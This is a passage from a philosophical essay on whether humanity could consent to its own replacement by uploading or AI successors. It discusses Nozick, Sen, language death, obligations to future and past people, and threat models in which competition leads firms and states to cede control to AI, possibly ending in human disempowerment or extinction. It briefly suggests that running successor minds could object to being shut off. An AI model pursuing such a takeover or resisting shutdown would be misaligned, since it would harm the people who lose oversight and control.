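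If the argument works for money, it also seems to work for people choosing to leave the world. If each person starts with rightful control of her own body and savings, and people then choose to leave one at a time, the empty world that results would be just.

G. A. Cohen replied in 1977 that the bystanders' shares do change in one important way, since what people can do with their property depends on what others own. A rich enough Chamberlain might gain power over people who never bought a ticket. The objection is stronger when the others disappear altogether. A farmer who stays keeps her land, but she loses most of her options when her customers, the vet and anyone her son might have married all choose to go.

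Nozick considered a similar case, in which 26 women and 26 men all want to marry and all rank the possible partners in the same order. The most popular pair marry, then the next, until the last two can only marry each other or stay single, though each would have preferred someone else. Nozick held that their choice is still voluntary, because the other 50 people only did what they had a right to do. By that reasoning, the last farmer who uploads out of loneliness does so voluntarily.

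His theory gives her some protection. Nozick held that nobody may use property rights to leave others worse off than they would be without such rights, so the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes. The ten hold-outs in their valley could therefore demand water from a river that their former neighbours had signed over. But they could not demand a vet, because people can hardly claim a right to others' company. A teacher who moves away from a village, for example, does not wrong the people who stay.

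Nozick's argument thus still holds as an account of what each leaver may do, but it is a much weaker reason to be content with the result. Justice in his sense concerns whether anyone violated anyone's rights, so in the dilemma everyone could act justly and still think the outcome is terrible.

### Sen's theorem

The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970, in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, that individual rights and unanimous preferences can conflict. He looked for a method of ranking possible worlds that meets three conditions:

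1. It works whatever people happen to prefer.
2. If everyone prefers one world to another, it ranks that world higher.
3. At least two people each have a private matter on which their own preference settles the ranking.

Sen showed that no method meets all three. In his example, a prudish man and a lewd man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to have to read it, but would rather read it himself than see it go unread. If each man decides whether to read it himself, the lewd man reads it and the prude doesn't, even though both would prefer the prude to read it instead.

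The dilemma has the same structure, which is easiest to see with two people, Ruth and Karl. With one other person, *p* is either 1 or 0.

- If both stay, each gets 10.
- If Ruth leaves alone, she gets 12 and Karl gets 0. If Karl leaves alone, the scores are reversed.
- If both leave, each gets 2.

Suppose Ruth and Karl each have the final say over their own exit. If Karl stays, Ruth prefers to leave, so the world where she leaves alone ranks above the world where both stay. Once she has left, Karl prefers to leave too, so the world where both leave ranks above the world where she leaves alone. But both of them prefer staying together to leaving together, so the world where both stay ranks above the world where both leave. The ranking is circular, so no world ranks highest.

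Respecting people's choices can therefore mean letting each person decide about her own exit or following a preference that everyone shares, and these are incompatible. "Choice" gives no guidance until somebody specifies which is meant. Goertzel defines it as individuals deciding their own destiny, which is closer to the first meaning.

The theorem doesn't show that the two always conflict. They agree in the case of the shared wish. They don't conflict in the tipping case either, because the world where everyone stays satisfies everyone's rights and preferences. People fail to reach that world or to stay in it.

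Nozick also replied to Sen, arguing that rights shouldn't be treated as a way of ranking worlds. In his view, people use their rights first, which fixes certain facts about the world, and society then chooses among what remains. This removes the circle. But if all 8 billion people use their right to leave, they have already fixed whether humanity continues, and society has nothing left to choose. Ruth and Karl could escape this by promising each other to stay. But among 8 billion people, each would do best if everyone else made the promise and she didn't.

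### Groups that shrank by their members' choices

Languages often die in much the way the tipping case describes. Parents speak the larger language to their children because it brings better jobs, and with each family that switches, the smaller language becomes less useful to the rest. In *Modelling the dynamics of language death* (2003), Daniel Abrams and Steven Strogatz modelled this with an equation in which people switch to a language faster the more speakers and status it has. They fitted it to the decline of languages including Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and Quechua. With their average values, a language with 40% of the status, against its rival's 60%, dies out unless at least about 79% of people speak it. The model leaves out bilingual speakers, and in later versions that include them, both languages can survive.

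The parents' choice is hard to fault. In 1992 the linguist Peter Ladefoged wrote that he had asked a speaker of Dahalo, a dying language of Kenya, whether his teenage sons spoke it. The man smiled as he said that they spoke only Swahili. He was proud that they had been to school, and Ladefoged questioned whether he had any right to call him wrong. The father had agreed to his sons speaking only Swahili without making any decision about the future of Dahalo.

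Many languages, however, declined because teachers beat children for speaking them, so the decline wasn't consensual. Where people freely chose to switch languages, they survived the change, and their grandchildren can still learn the old language if someone recorded it. Bilingual people could also belong to both groups, an option that isn't open to someone who gives up her body.

Cochlear implants raise a similar worry for Deaf communities, whose members share a sign language and regard themselves as a cultural minority. In *Defending Deaf Culture* (2005), the philosopher Robert Sparrow took seriously the activists' argument that implanting most deaf children threatens to end this culture. Over nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, so Deaf culture has mostly passed between generations through schools and clubs. Each couple decides about one child and may decide well, but as fewer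 children sign, the schools close and signing becomes a lonelier choice for the next deaf child.

Hearing parents, who are mostly outsiders to the Deaf community, make most of the decisions about cochlear implants for small children. Deaf adults, whose community is at stake, have no part in them. The case is therefore a poor model of extinction by consent, but quite a good one of a group whose future depends on choices its members don't make. An implant is also less final than uploading, because a child who has one can still learn to sign and can take off the external part of the device.

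The Shakers come closest to a group that ended itself on principle. This Christian sect practised celibacy and had several thousand members in the United States in the mid-nineteenth century. It grew by conversion and by raising orphans, most of whom left as adults. By the 2020s only two or three Shakers remained, at Sabbathday Lake in Maine. Each member had freely chosen a life without children, but not the end of the sect, because they hoped for converts.

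In the middle of the twentieth century, Shaker leaders at Canterbury, New Hampshire, decided to stop admitting members and closed the covenant that newcomers had to sign. The community at Sabbathday Lake disagreed and went on accepting people. Shakers had long made private vows, but the separate decision to stop produced the hold-outs.

The comparison with the Shakers fails because they lived among other people. Their neighbours could join them, and anyone who reads their books could revive the sect a century from now. Members who changed their minds also had somewhere to go. Humanity has no neighbours who could join it, unless successor minds count as converts, and only the successors could revive it after extinction.

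### Handing over under competition

In all these cases, someone who refused to go along could at least keep refusing, but a firm that refuses to use a better machine may not be able to.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) described how firms might hand over their decisions to AI. At first, people check everything an AI produces. After months without a mistake, managers remove the checks to save money. Later they give the AI open-ended goals, then a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Firms and countries that hold back lose to those that don't.

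*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extended this argument from firms to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. In the United States, wages have made up around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards who will obey him. If AI does the work, that dependence disappears. The paper compares the result to states funded by oil revenue, which rely less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to those citizens.

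Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without any AI scheming or rebelling, and without becoming poor. In what they call relative disempowerment, people grow richer while losing influence, like the people who ceded 5% of their holdings each year and ended up with twice the wealth but under 1% of the total. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. They think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

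They argue that using one system to correct another would only move the problem. If the state taxed the AI firms and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state for everything, while the state would hardly depend on them. Opting out could also become impossible, just as people already can't deal with a court without a lawyer.

*Gradual Disempowerment* identifies a risk but gives no probability for it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such gradual scenarios assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption. The objection is fair, since chip factories and power grids need working institutions, and an economy that stopped serving people might also stop serving the companies that build AI. Such a breakdown would be unwelcome, but it would interrupt the handover.

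Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser, made a similar argument in a lecture at Harvard in October 2026. The written version, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, carries a note that the views are his own. Ball imagines a company whose AI does the research, negotiates the contracts and allocates the capital. If human managers only slow it down, its owners have a strong reason to hand control to the AI. Each act of delegation can make sense by itself, but together they can end human primacy, by which he means humanity's position as the main actor on Earth. He thinks the belief that this is inevitable, or at least very hard to avoid, is widespread in the AI industry but rarely voiced, and he calls it the "silent consensus".

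Ball rejects that belief. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he argues that humans built civilisation and are the stewards of what they inherited. He adds that a citizen doesn't lose her standing because her neighbour has better judgement, and he sees no reason a cleverer machine should take it from her. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* argues that he gives virtue no role and so never explains what makes human primacy worth having.

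There is also a gap between his argument and his conclusion. The right to follow one's own path belongs to individuals, and in his example individuals following their own paths give up control. Ball himself says that no "we" decides what to do. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this account, a group can fail at the first step if it can't come together to choose any goals. Eight billion people may each manage their own affairs well and still be unable to choose goals together. In that case, humanity hasn't made any decision, including one to hand over control.

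### The dispute over "handoverism"

By November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, was calling the plan of letting AIs take charge "handoverism". The dispute became public on 25 November, when Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, they believed that humans will and should safely hand over authority rather than fight to keep it. Anthropic disputed this.

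Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the suggestion that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI "absurd". In his answer, reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that advocates of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that people should not trade self-determination for efficiency even if the promise were true. He thinks the same holds for government by AI. He distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug, and has mixed views on automating those. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that he also dismissed some rivals' talk of human agency as "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", since they keep releasing more capable automation themselves.

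OpenAI's leaders had taken up the theme earlier that month. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* quotes Altman, the company's chief executive, as writing that "people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter than people an AI may become. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control. They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

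So hardly anyone defended a handover under their own name. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, opposed one too, but Nash, in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’*, quotes him as finding it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" alongside an AI a thousand times smarter than people. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, thinks the companies have no better plan than a handover, though they know people don't want one. The only alternative he considers less bad is not building superintelligent AI. He quotes an OpenAI employee, posting as roon, who observes that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to the machines, whatever their original goals.

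Amodei's distinction is the main point on which he and *Gradual Disempowerment* disagree. If people's influence over the state rests partly on the state's need for their work and taxes, then automating tasks can reduce that influence even if nobody hands over the power to govern. A parliament might keep all its formal powers but no longer be able to risk acting against the systems that fund the state. Amodei could answer that a democracy can foresee this and restrict automation in time, and he accepts that society may need to slow or stop some uses of AI. That would require governments to act while they still depend on voters' work and taxes.

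### Does yielding to competitors count as consent?

The case for yes is stronger than it may look. A rival who cuts his prices has every right to do so and isn't threatening anyone. People constantly do things because their competitors do them, and we still hold them to the contracts they sign. If a baker buys an oven because every other baker has one, she has agreed to buy it. Nozick's remark about the last couple applies to her too.

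But the baker's agreement to buy the oven doesn't show that she wanted a world in which every baker needs one. In a 1973 essay on hockey helmets, the economist Thomas Schelling quoted a professional player who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but did so because the others did. The player said nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Someone who saw the players without helmets could have wrongly concluded that they preferred a league where nobody wore one.

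The AI companies have said something similar about themselves. OpenAI wrote that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost", and called for shared standards so that cautious firms would not fall behind. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei also wanted a law. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, quotes his reason: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

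A person who asks for a law against what she is doing has not agreed to everyone doing it, provided she is sincere. Ya Libnan also quotes David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council and calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large firms can afford. Sincere concern and self-interest can coexist, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of each there is. The pauses are better evidence of sincerity than the essays, because the companies gave something up by pausing.

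Competition also distorts any later attempt to find out what people wanted, because agreement among those who remain means little if the others were removed for refusing. Suppose firms that refuse to hand decisions to AI begin with half the market, and their sales shrink by a fifth each year relative to their rivals'. After 20 years they have about 1% of the market. A survey weighted by sales would then show 99% support for the handover, up from 50%, even though no manager had changed her mind.

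Most of the people affected never took part in the market for AI. A clerk whose wages fall because his employer automated the office has not agreed to anything. Consensual extinction, as defined here, requires the agreement of every person affected. A handover driven by competition falls far short of that, even if every manager who delegated a decision did so freely.

Ezra Klein's New York Times column, which a Bulgarian site translated as *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, imagines offering all Americans a red button together. Pressing it would make China far more powerful than the United States, and Americans could never take back control. In return, they would get cheap energy, new medicines and more wealth than they have ever had. Klein says AI's promoters offer much the same deal, with AI in China's place. People could knowingly accept or refuse such an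 offer, but in a gradual handover nobody asks them.

The handover might still end in agreements that look valid. After a few decades, people with plenty of money but no influence could decide one by one that they had little left to gain from human life, pass every test of understanding, and upload. If the handover had begun from a just situation and nobody's rights had been violated, Nozick's rule would count the result as just, even though most of these people had never agreed to the loss of influence that made leaving attractive.

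## If everyone alive agrees, is anyone wronged?

Suppose that no rumour started the departures and no competitor forced anyone to agree. All adults on Earth were asked on their consent forms whether humanity should end, understood the question, thought about it for years and answered yes. None of these adults seems to have a complaint, but children, the dead and people who will now never exist might.

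### Dying out and being gone

Torres distinguishes two meanings of "extinction". Going Extinct is the process by which the last people disappear, and Being Extinct is the state of the world afterwards. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if it makes people suffer or kills them against their will. People disagree about whether there is anything else to object to.

On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only insofar as the process of dying out is bad, so if people everywhere chose to have no children, nothing bad would have happened. Torres holds a view of this kind, with some qualifications. On a further-loss view, Being Extinct, the state that follows, is bad as well. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy but thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Pro-extinctionists,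 such as the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement (whose motto is "May we live long and die out"), think Being Extinct would be better than carrying on, though most of them reject killing.

Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone to remain childless. An equivalence theorist would see nothing bad in this, a further-loss theorist would see a colossal tragedy, and most pro-extinctionists would be delighted. But a further-loss theorist who, like Bostrom, uses "humanity" in the broad sense Torres complained about could consider an empty planet the worst of all outcomes and still be content with a planet full of successors.

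An outcome can be bad without wronging anyone, as when lightning burns down a forest that nobody has ever seen. If extinction is bad only in that way, nobody has a complaint against it. A critic who claims that extinction wrongs someone has to identify who is wronged.

### People who will never be conceived

Torres cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasts another 10 million years at a steady population. If consensual extinction wrongs these people, they far outnumber anyone else it wrongs.

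On a person-affecting view, an act can be wrong only if it is worse for, or wrongs, some particular individual. *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (Narveson, 1967) gave an early argument of this kind while defending utilitarianism against the charge that it obliges people to have as many happy children as they can. Narveson argued that whenever we have a duty, we must be able to say whose happiness is at stake. Suppose nine people each have a happiness of 1, and two of them have a child whose happiness is 2. The average rises from 1 to 1.1, but none of the nine is happier, and the child isn't happier than she was before, because she didn't exist. Narveson compares this to a king who promises his subjects that their happiness will increase, then annexes a city of cheerful Martians, which raises the average without making any of his original subjects happier.

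Narveson points out that a duty to keep promises doesn't oblige anyone to make as many promises as possible. In the same way, a duty to make people happy doesn't oblige anyone to produce more people. He later wrote that utilitarianism commits us to making people happy but not to creating more of them. He thinks population size is a matter of taste, except where it affects those who already exist.

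Heyd (1992), in *Genethics*, reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of value. He thinks things are good only for someone, so nothing has value in a world without valuers. When God finds the creation very good in Genesis, Heyd takes this to mean that it is good for God. If there is no God, the world can be good only for human beings, and Heyd calls it absurd to ask to whom they owe the continuation of their species. In his view, having children makes duties possible but isn't itself a duty. But successors who cared about things would presumably be valuers too, and the world would still be good for them.

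In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns uses a different test, from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. Roughly, an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four objections to extinction: it prevents millions of people from being born, it ends rational life and civilisation, it causes existing people pain or death, and it traumatises them. She argues that contractualists can admit only the last two. As Torres quotes her, extinction would not be wrong if it had no involuntary bad effects on the interests of people who exist now. Consent makes most of the effects voluntary, so a consensual extinction comes close to passing her test.

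### The miserable child

Nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong for a couple to have a child who they know would live in constant pain. This is hard to explain on the person-affecting view. On that view, people have no duty to have happy children, because a happy child is no better off for having been born. There is nothing to compare her life with. But by the same reasoning, a miserable child is no worse off for having been born, so it seems permissible to have her.

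Narveson's answer depends on how general duties work. The duty not to inflict suffering applies to every existing person. A couple without children can't break it towards their child, because they have none, but a couple who have a miserable child do break it. Likewise, leaving someone unconceived can't break a duty to make everyone as happy as possible. Bennett (1978), in *On maximizing happiness*, agrees that the wrong lies in the misery of an actual person, not in a threat to a possible one.

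This explains who has a complaint and who doesn't, but not why a happy child's happiness, which would also be real, should count for nothing. Suppose a life contains 80 points of happiness and 10 of suffering. Parents who count only the suffering have a reason not to have the child and, as far as the child is concerned, no reason to have it. Since every life contains some suffering, it would follow that nobody should have children except for someone else's sake. The philosopher David Benatar reaches much the same conclusion by a different argument, and thinks that people should stop having children. On his view, the victims are the people who will be born if humanity continues.

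In June 2010 the ethicist Peter Singer discussed Benatar's book in the *New York Times*. Christianity Today's *Peter Singer's Swan Song* (2010) quotes his controversial question, "Why don't we make ourselves the last generation on earth?" His answer drew less attention. According to the passage quoted in First Things' *Peter Singer*, he thought it would be wrong to choose a universe without sentient beings. He judged that life is worth living for most people and hoped that there would be far less suffering within a century or two.

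Singer therefore counts the good lives of future people in favour of continuing, although their absence would wrong nobody. But Philosophy News' *Make the World a Better Place* quotes him as assuming a choice between a world like ours and one with no sentient beings at all. So his reason for rejecting the empty universe applies to consensual extinction if the successors feel nothing, but not if they have rich and happy lives.

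A defender of the person-affecting view can avoid Benatar's conclusion by judging each life as a whole. A child with 80 points of happiness and 10 of suffering has no complaint about being born, while a child with the figures reversed does. Happiness can then cancel a complaint without giving anyone a reason to create more happy people. Promises work the same way, so this is less contrived than it may look. Keeping a promise prevents a complaint but gives nobody a reason to make another promise. If this is right, the 500 trillion have no complaint.

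### Children and others who can't agree

Children, unlike people not yet born, already exist, and an agreement among all adults would leave them out. About a quarter of the people alive are under fifteen.

Parents can consent to an operation their child needs. But when a decision is irreversible and can safely wait, there is a strong case for leaving it to her. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this a child's right to an open future. A healthy ten-year-old can wait eight years to decide whether to upload, so her parents shouldn't decide for her. They also shouldn't give her inheritance to the successors. If she were dying, however, uploading might be her only chance, and her parents would have to accept or refuse the risk on her behalf.

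Uploading by unanimous consent would therefore take at least eighteen years from the last birth. That is a small delay for a species, but a girl who grows up among six billion adults, all waiting for her to turn eighteen, may not feel very free to say no.

Some adults can't consent either. Torres cites an estimate that 55 million people have dementia. If a man with dementia said clearly before his illness what he would want, his guardian can follow his wishes. A woman who has never been able to make such decisions needs a guardian who considers only her interests, not the convenience of everyone else. If nobody can show that uploading would be good for her, she should live out her life with people or machines to look after her. Waiting for the longest such lives to end would delay human extinction by about a century.

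When everyone stops having children, the children already alive are still harmed indirectly. Torres argues that the end of humanity could cause a kind of suffering that ordinary disasters don't, because nobody could truthfully say "It's not the end of the world." The philosopher Samuel Scheffler expects that many people who knew extinction was near would become despondent and lose interest in much of what gives their lives value. Even Benatar thinks the last people's lives might be so wretched that some further births could be justified, to let the population shrink in stages. The successors could at least staff the hospitals. But unlike the adults who agreed to extinction, the children haven't accepted the risk of this suffering, so Finneron-Burns's point about involuntary trauma applies fully to them.

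Members of the last generation have only a partial complaint about being last. They make themselves last by deciding, as adults, not to have children, but they don't choose a childhood in which each school closes after they leave it. Narveson allows that the effects on existing people can be a moral reason to have a child, so adults might have some reason to provide these children with younger companions. Those companions would then need younger companions of their own, so unless humanity never ends, some children must be the youngest people in the world.

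The children alive when the adults decide have the clearest complaint, because they would have existed whatever the adults chose and could have grown up in a world with a human future. But nobody is obliged to have a baby to keep someone else's child company. Instead, the adults seem to owe these children good schools, one another's company and a real chance to decide differently.

A gradual decline makes that chance harder to preserve. Torres notes that estimates of the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to survive range from 150 to 40,000. If births fell as fast as in the earlier example of the childless route, the twelfth new generation would have about 15,000 members and the seventeenth about 60. People born that late might want to rebuild humanity but be unable to because of their ancestors' choices. The successors could largely prevent this by storing eggs and sperm from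 a few tens of thousands of people and keeping them usable until everyone who might want them has died.

### What the dead gave up

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that even a unanimous extinction would wrong the people who sacrificed their lives, health or livelihoods for posterity. In their example, Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a dying stranger, and this shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis within four months. Jeff seems to have wronged Michael by wasting the gift, even though Michael had no obligation to give it. Kaczmarek and Beard think that humanity would wrong its forebears in the same way if it ended itself.

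Finneron-Burns replied in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that people don't betray a trust if they never agreed to anything. If she gave her neighbours a million dollars hoping they would start a college fund for their children, and they bought a new kitchen instead, she would have no grounds to feel betrayed. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, answer that the neighbours do betray her trust but may be justified, since doing without the kitchen would be a sacrifice of their own. In their sense, a giver trusts people to respond to the moral reasons her sacrifice creates, whether or not they do as she wished.

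She also asked what it takes to realise the full benefit of a sacrifice. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that a sacrifice can always become more worthwhile, so the living have never done enough. That could commit every generation to having another one, for as long as the sun lasts. They therefore limit the duty. Its strength depends on how much more worthwhile we could make the sacrifice, how much we would have to give up to do so, and how well this fits the burdens we are inclined to take on anyway. It also never requires anyone to give up more than the person who made the sacrifice did.

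Raising two children is a smaller sacrifice than dying in a war, so that last limit wouldn't excuse many people. But Kaczmarek and Beard also say that a decisive obligation to the past should be consistent with our own conception of a good life. If everyone has thoughtfully decided against having children, an obligation to have them is hardly consistent with that conception. Their argument was meant to show that extinction can be wrong even if everyone agrees to it, but by their own account the duty is weaker when everyone wants to stop having children.

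The argument faces a bigger problem when successors would replace us. Suppose a soldier's death in 1944 has made 100 points of good possible so far, and will lead to another 1,000 if humans continue or another 2,000 if successors take over. His death is then more worthwhile if humanity hands over to the successors, and the people who refuse are wasting his sacrifice. Kaczmarek and Beard can't object that he died for his grandchildren and had never heard of successor minds, because they have said that the living should respond to moral reasons, not to the wishes of the dead. If they did let wishes count, they would have to count all of them, including those of the many ancestors who made sacrifices so that their descendants would keep their religion.

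Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, also looks to the past, but he is sceptical of debts to the dead. He develops Bennett's thought that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because it is exciting and has long projects still under way. Knutzen thinks some of these projects have a goal, such as the scientific understanding of nature, and that progress towards a worthwhile goal is valuable even if it makes nobody better off. He assumes art is different, since people can keep making art but can't finish it.

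Knutzen compares science to a relay race that lasts many lifetimes, in which runners who die along the way still win if their team does. He describes the value of progress as impersonal, meaning that it doesn't depend on which people carry the work forward or on whether any particular person finds it meaningful. He doesn't claim that dead scientists would have a complaint against anyone who abandoned the work.

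Knutzen assumes that those who continue our projects will be human. His reasons don't require this, though, because successors who took over our laboratories could also understand nature, and probably sooner. Newton would have contributed to their success as much as to ours. But someone persuaded by Knutzen could reasonably refuse to hand over to successors with no interest in our questions. Knutzen also accepts that his reason for continuing would no longer apply if humanity completed every project of this kind.

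### Humanity itself

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that humanity's suicide would be impermissible even if everyone alive agreed to it. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he accepted that an individual's right to suicide is debatable, but held that humanity has no such right.

Jonas thought that a man may stake his own life, and in an emergency a statesman may stake his nation's future, but nobody may stake the existence of humanity, because it isn't theirs to bet. He also believed that we have an unconditional duty to ensure that there are human beings. He thought we owe this duty to what he called the idea of man rather than to future individuals, since people who don't exist have no rights.

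Jonas used metaphysics to support that duty. Living things have purposes, and he held that a world with purposes is better in itself than one without. Human beings are the only creatures we know of that can take responsibility for what they do. Torres quotes his description of us as "the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world". If we vanished, responsibility would vanish too, so Jonas concluded that our most basic responsibility is to make sure beings like us continue to exist.

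Readers who don't share Jonas's metaphysics can still accept his argument about gambling. It is a powerful objection to any company that risks everyone's life without asking. It has much less force here, because everyone who could agree has agreed, and no future people will exist to lose the bet. The children are the exception, but their complaint doesn't depend on Jonas's argument.

The argument from responsibility is weaker. Without responsible beings nobody would have any duties, but it doesn't follow that we must keep responsible beings in existence, for the same reason that Narveson gave about promises. To close this gap, Jonas needs his claim that purpose is good. Even then, his argument doesn't show that human life must continue, as he wanted, because successors might also have purposes and take responsibility for their actions. Any life that was free in the relevant way would satisfy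 his reasons. Those reasons do count against some successors. For instance, it is doubtful that Moravec's obedient robots could be responsible for anything.

Could humanity itself be a victim, even though it has no wants apart from its members'? Finneron-Burns thinks that if something could benefit humanity as such, it would have to be a longer existence. One human living for two billion years would then be better for humanity than six billion people living together over the next five thousand, which is hard to believe. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that a species can be valuable for more than its lifespan, such as for its traditions and the bonds between parents and children. This shows that humanity may be precious, but not every precious thing can be wronged. Someone who burns down a cathedral wrongs the people who worship there and the people who love it, but not the building.

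### Successors nobody builds

Suppose people consider the whole proposal and reject it. They keep their bodies, have children and never build the successors. Shiller would say they had neglected a duty to improve the future, but it is much harder to say they wronged the minds they didn't build.

An unbuilt mind, like an unconceived child, isn't made worse off by never existing. Anyone who dismisses the 500 trillion unconceived humans because they can't complain must also dismiss the successors, however many or happy they might have been. If the successors' happiness is a reason to build them, human happiness is also a reason to have children. Someone who thinks the successors would be happier can still prefer them, but can't say that we owe it to them to build them.

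The prospect of misery is a reason not to build successors, just as it is a reason not to have children. If people built a mind that suffered, it would have a complaint against them, and copying it could multiply the victims, as Metzinger warned. Human parents take a similar risk, but they know from their own lives roughly what they are offering, while nobody has been a successor mind.

As with Conklin's superbeneficiaries, successors still at the design stage would have nothing to object to, but that changes once they exist. If people began the handover and then changed their minds, the successors already running could fairly object to having their power cut off, and could hold people to their promises.

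## Would anything be lost that better successors could not replace?

Suppose nobody has a complaint, because the children have grown up and consented for themselves, the people who couldn't consent have lived out their lives, and the successors are as joyful as their makers hoped. The result could still be worse than a world where humanity continued. A critic who thinks so has to say what the new world lacks, since it contains more joy and growth than the old one.

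### Are people replaceable?

Anyone who judges a world only by its total joy and growth will answer that nothing irreplaceable would be lost. If lives matter only for the good they contain, a better life makes up for the loss of a worse one. Philosophers call lives replaceable in this sense. Suppose a woman has 40 years left at a well-being of 5 out of 10, which comes to 200 points. If she dies painlessly in her sleep, and a new person who would not otherwise have existed lives for 40 years at 9, the total rises by 160 points, so someone who counts only total welfare has no reason to regret the change.

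Many philosophers think this is a good reason to stop judging the world that way. The animal rights philosopher Tom Regan complained in 1983 that utilitarians treat individuals like cups and care only about what is in them. Nebel (2021) adds in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* that if people really were containers of good, it would seem wrong not to swap one for a fuller one. Peter Singer accepted that animals with no idea of their own future are replaceable, but he did not accept this of beings who want to go on living.

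Consent weakens the objection a good deal. Most people are shocked by the idea that somebody could kill a woman who wanted to live and call it an improvement. If she has agreed to die, Singer's reason for treating her as irreplaceable no longer applies. On the childless route, nobody dies early. The successors replace people who would have been born later, and since those people never exist, nobody has treated them as mere containers for value. The remaining question is whether humanity as a whole, a way of life some 300,000 years old, is also only a container.

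People might do well to give up something of value even if their successors could not replace it. In *Value Receptacles* (2015), Richard Yetter Chappell argued that a utilitarian can want each person's happiness as a separate end. If a woman died and a newcomer took her place, such a utilitarian would regret her death, because the newcomer's happiness does not restore hers, while still thinking the exchange worthwhile.

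### Keeping what already exists

G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, and thinks people should sometimes refuse to replace them even with something of greater value. If someone happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one, Cohen thinks she has treated the old statue as a mere container for beauty, when the statue itself deserved her care.

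Cohen says a person can value a thing beyond the amount of value in it, either as the particular thing it is or because of its special relation to her. He adds that people must accept some things as given and not try to remake everything. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel 2015) illustrates the general idea with the Book of Job. God lets Satan destroy Job's family and wealth, and later gives him ten children and twice as many animals as before. Job may reasonably be pleased about the animals, but the new children don't make up for the dead ones.

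According to Cohen's principle, people have a reason to keep human languages, cities and friendships, and perhaps human ways of growing old, however well the successors would live. Cohen did not say how strong this reason is. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him asking readers not to expect him to weigh it against other truths. Ralf Bader's review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains Cohen's paper, describes this bias towards what already exists as non-absolute.

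On the earlier scores, consensual succession beats continuation by 26 points to 17. Counting existing value at a 50% premium would raise continuation to only 25.5, so the premium would have to exceed about 53% for continuation to win. The most convincing examples of the principle, such as keeping a statue rather than replacing it with a slightly better one, give little support for a premium that large.

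These cases may not need a special principle to explain them. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can explain many of them by counting historical significance as valuable for its own sake. A new statue can't have stood in the square during the revolution, and successors can't have been the people who painted the caves at Lascaux, so their world would lose some value of this kind. But consequentialists would weigh that loss against everything else of value, and the successors would soon have a history of their own.

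Cohen's principle also stops counting in humanity's favour once the handover is complete. Nebel imagines All Souls, the Oxford college that Cohen loved, turning itself into a Christian rock label. If the new All Souls has some value, Cohen's principle gives people a reason to keep it as it is, but no reason to bring the old college back. Likewise, once humans had gone, the principle would give a reason to keep the successors, but none to revive humanity from stored eggs and sperm.

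### Would the ending be bad for humanity?

Nebel has a more basic objection to Cohen. Even if it is a mistake to care only about the value of things, that doesn't explain why people should keep a thing when they could have a better one. They have no reason to preserve a sandcastle forever, or to prolong a pleasant sensation when a more pleasant one is available. So a defender of humanity has to show that it differs from such things.

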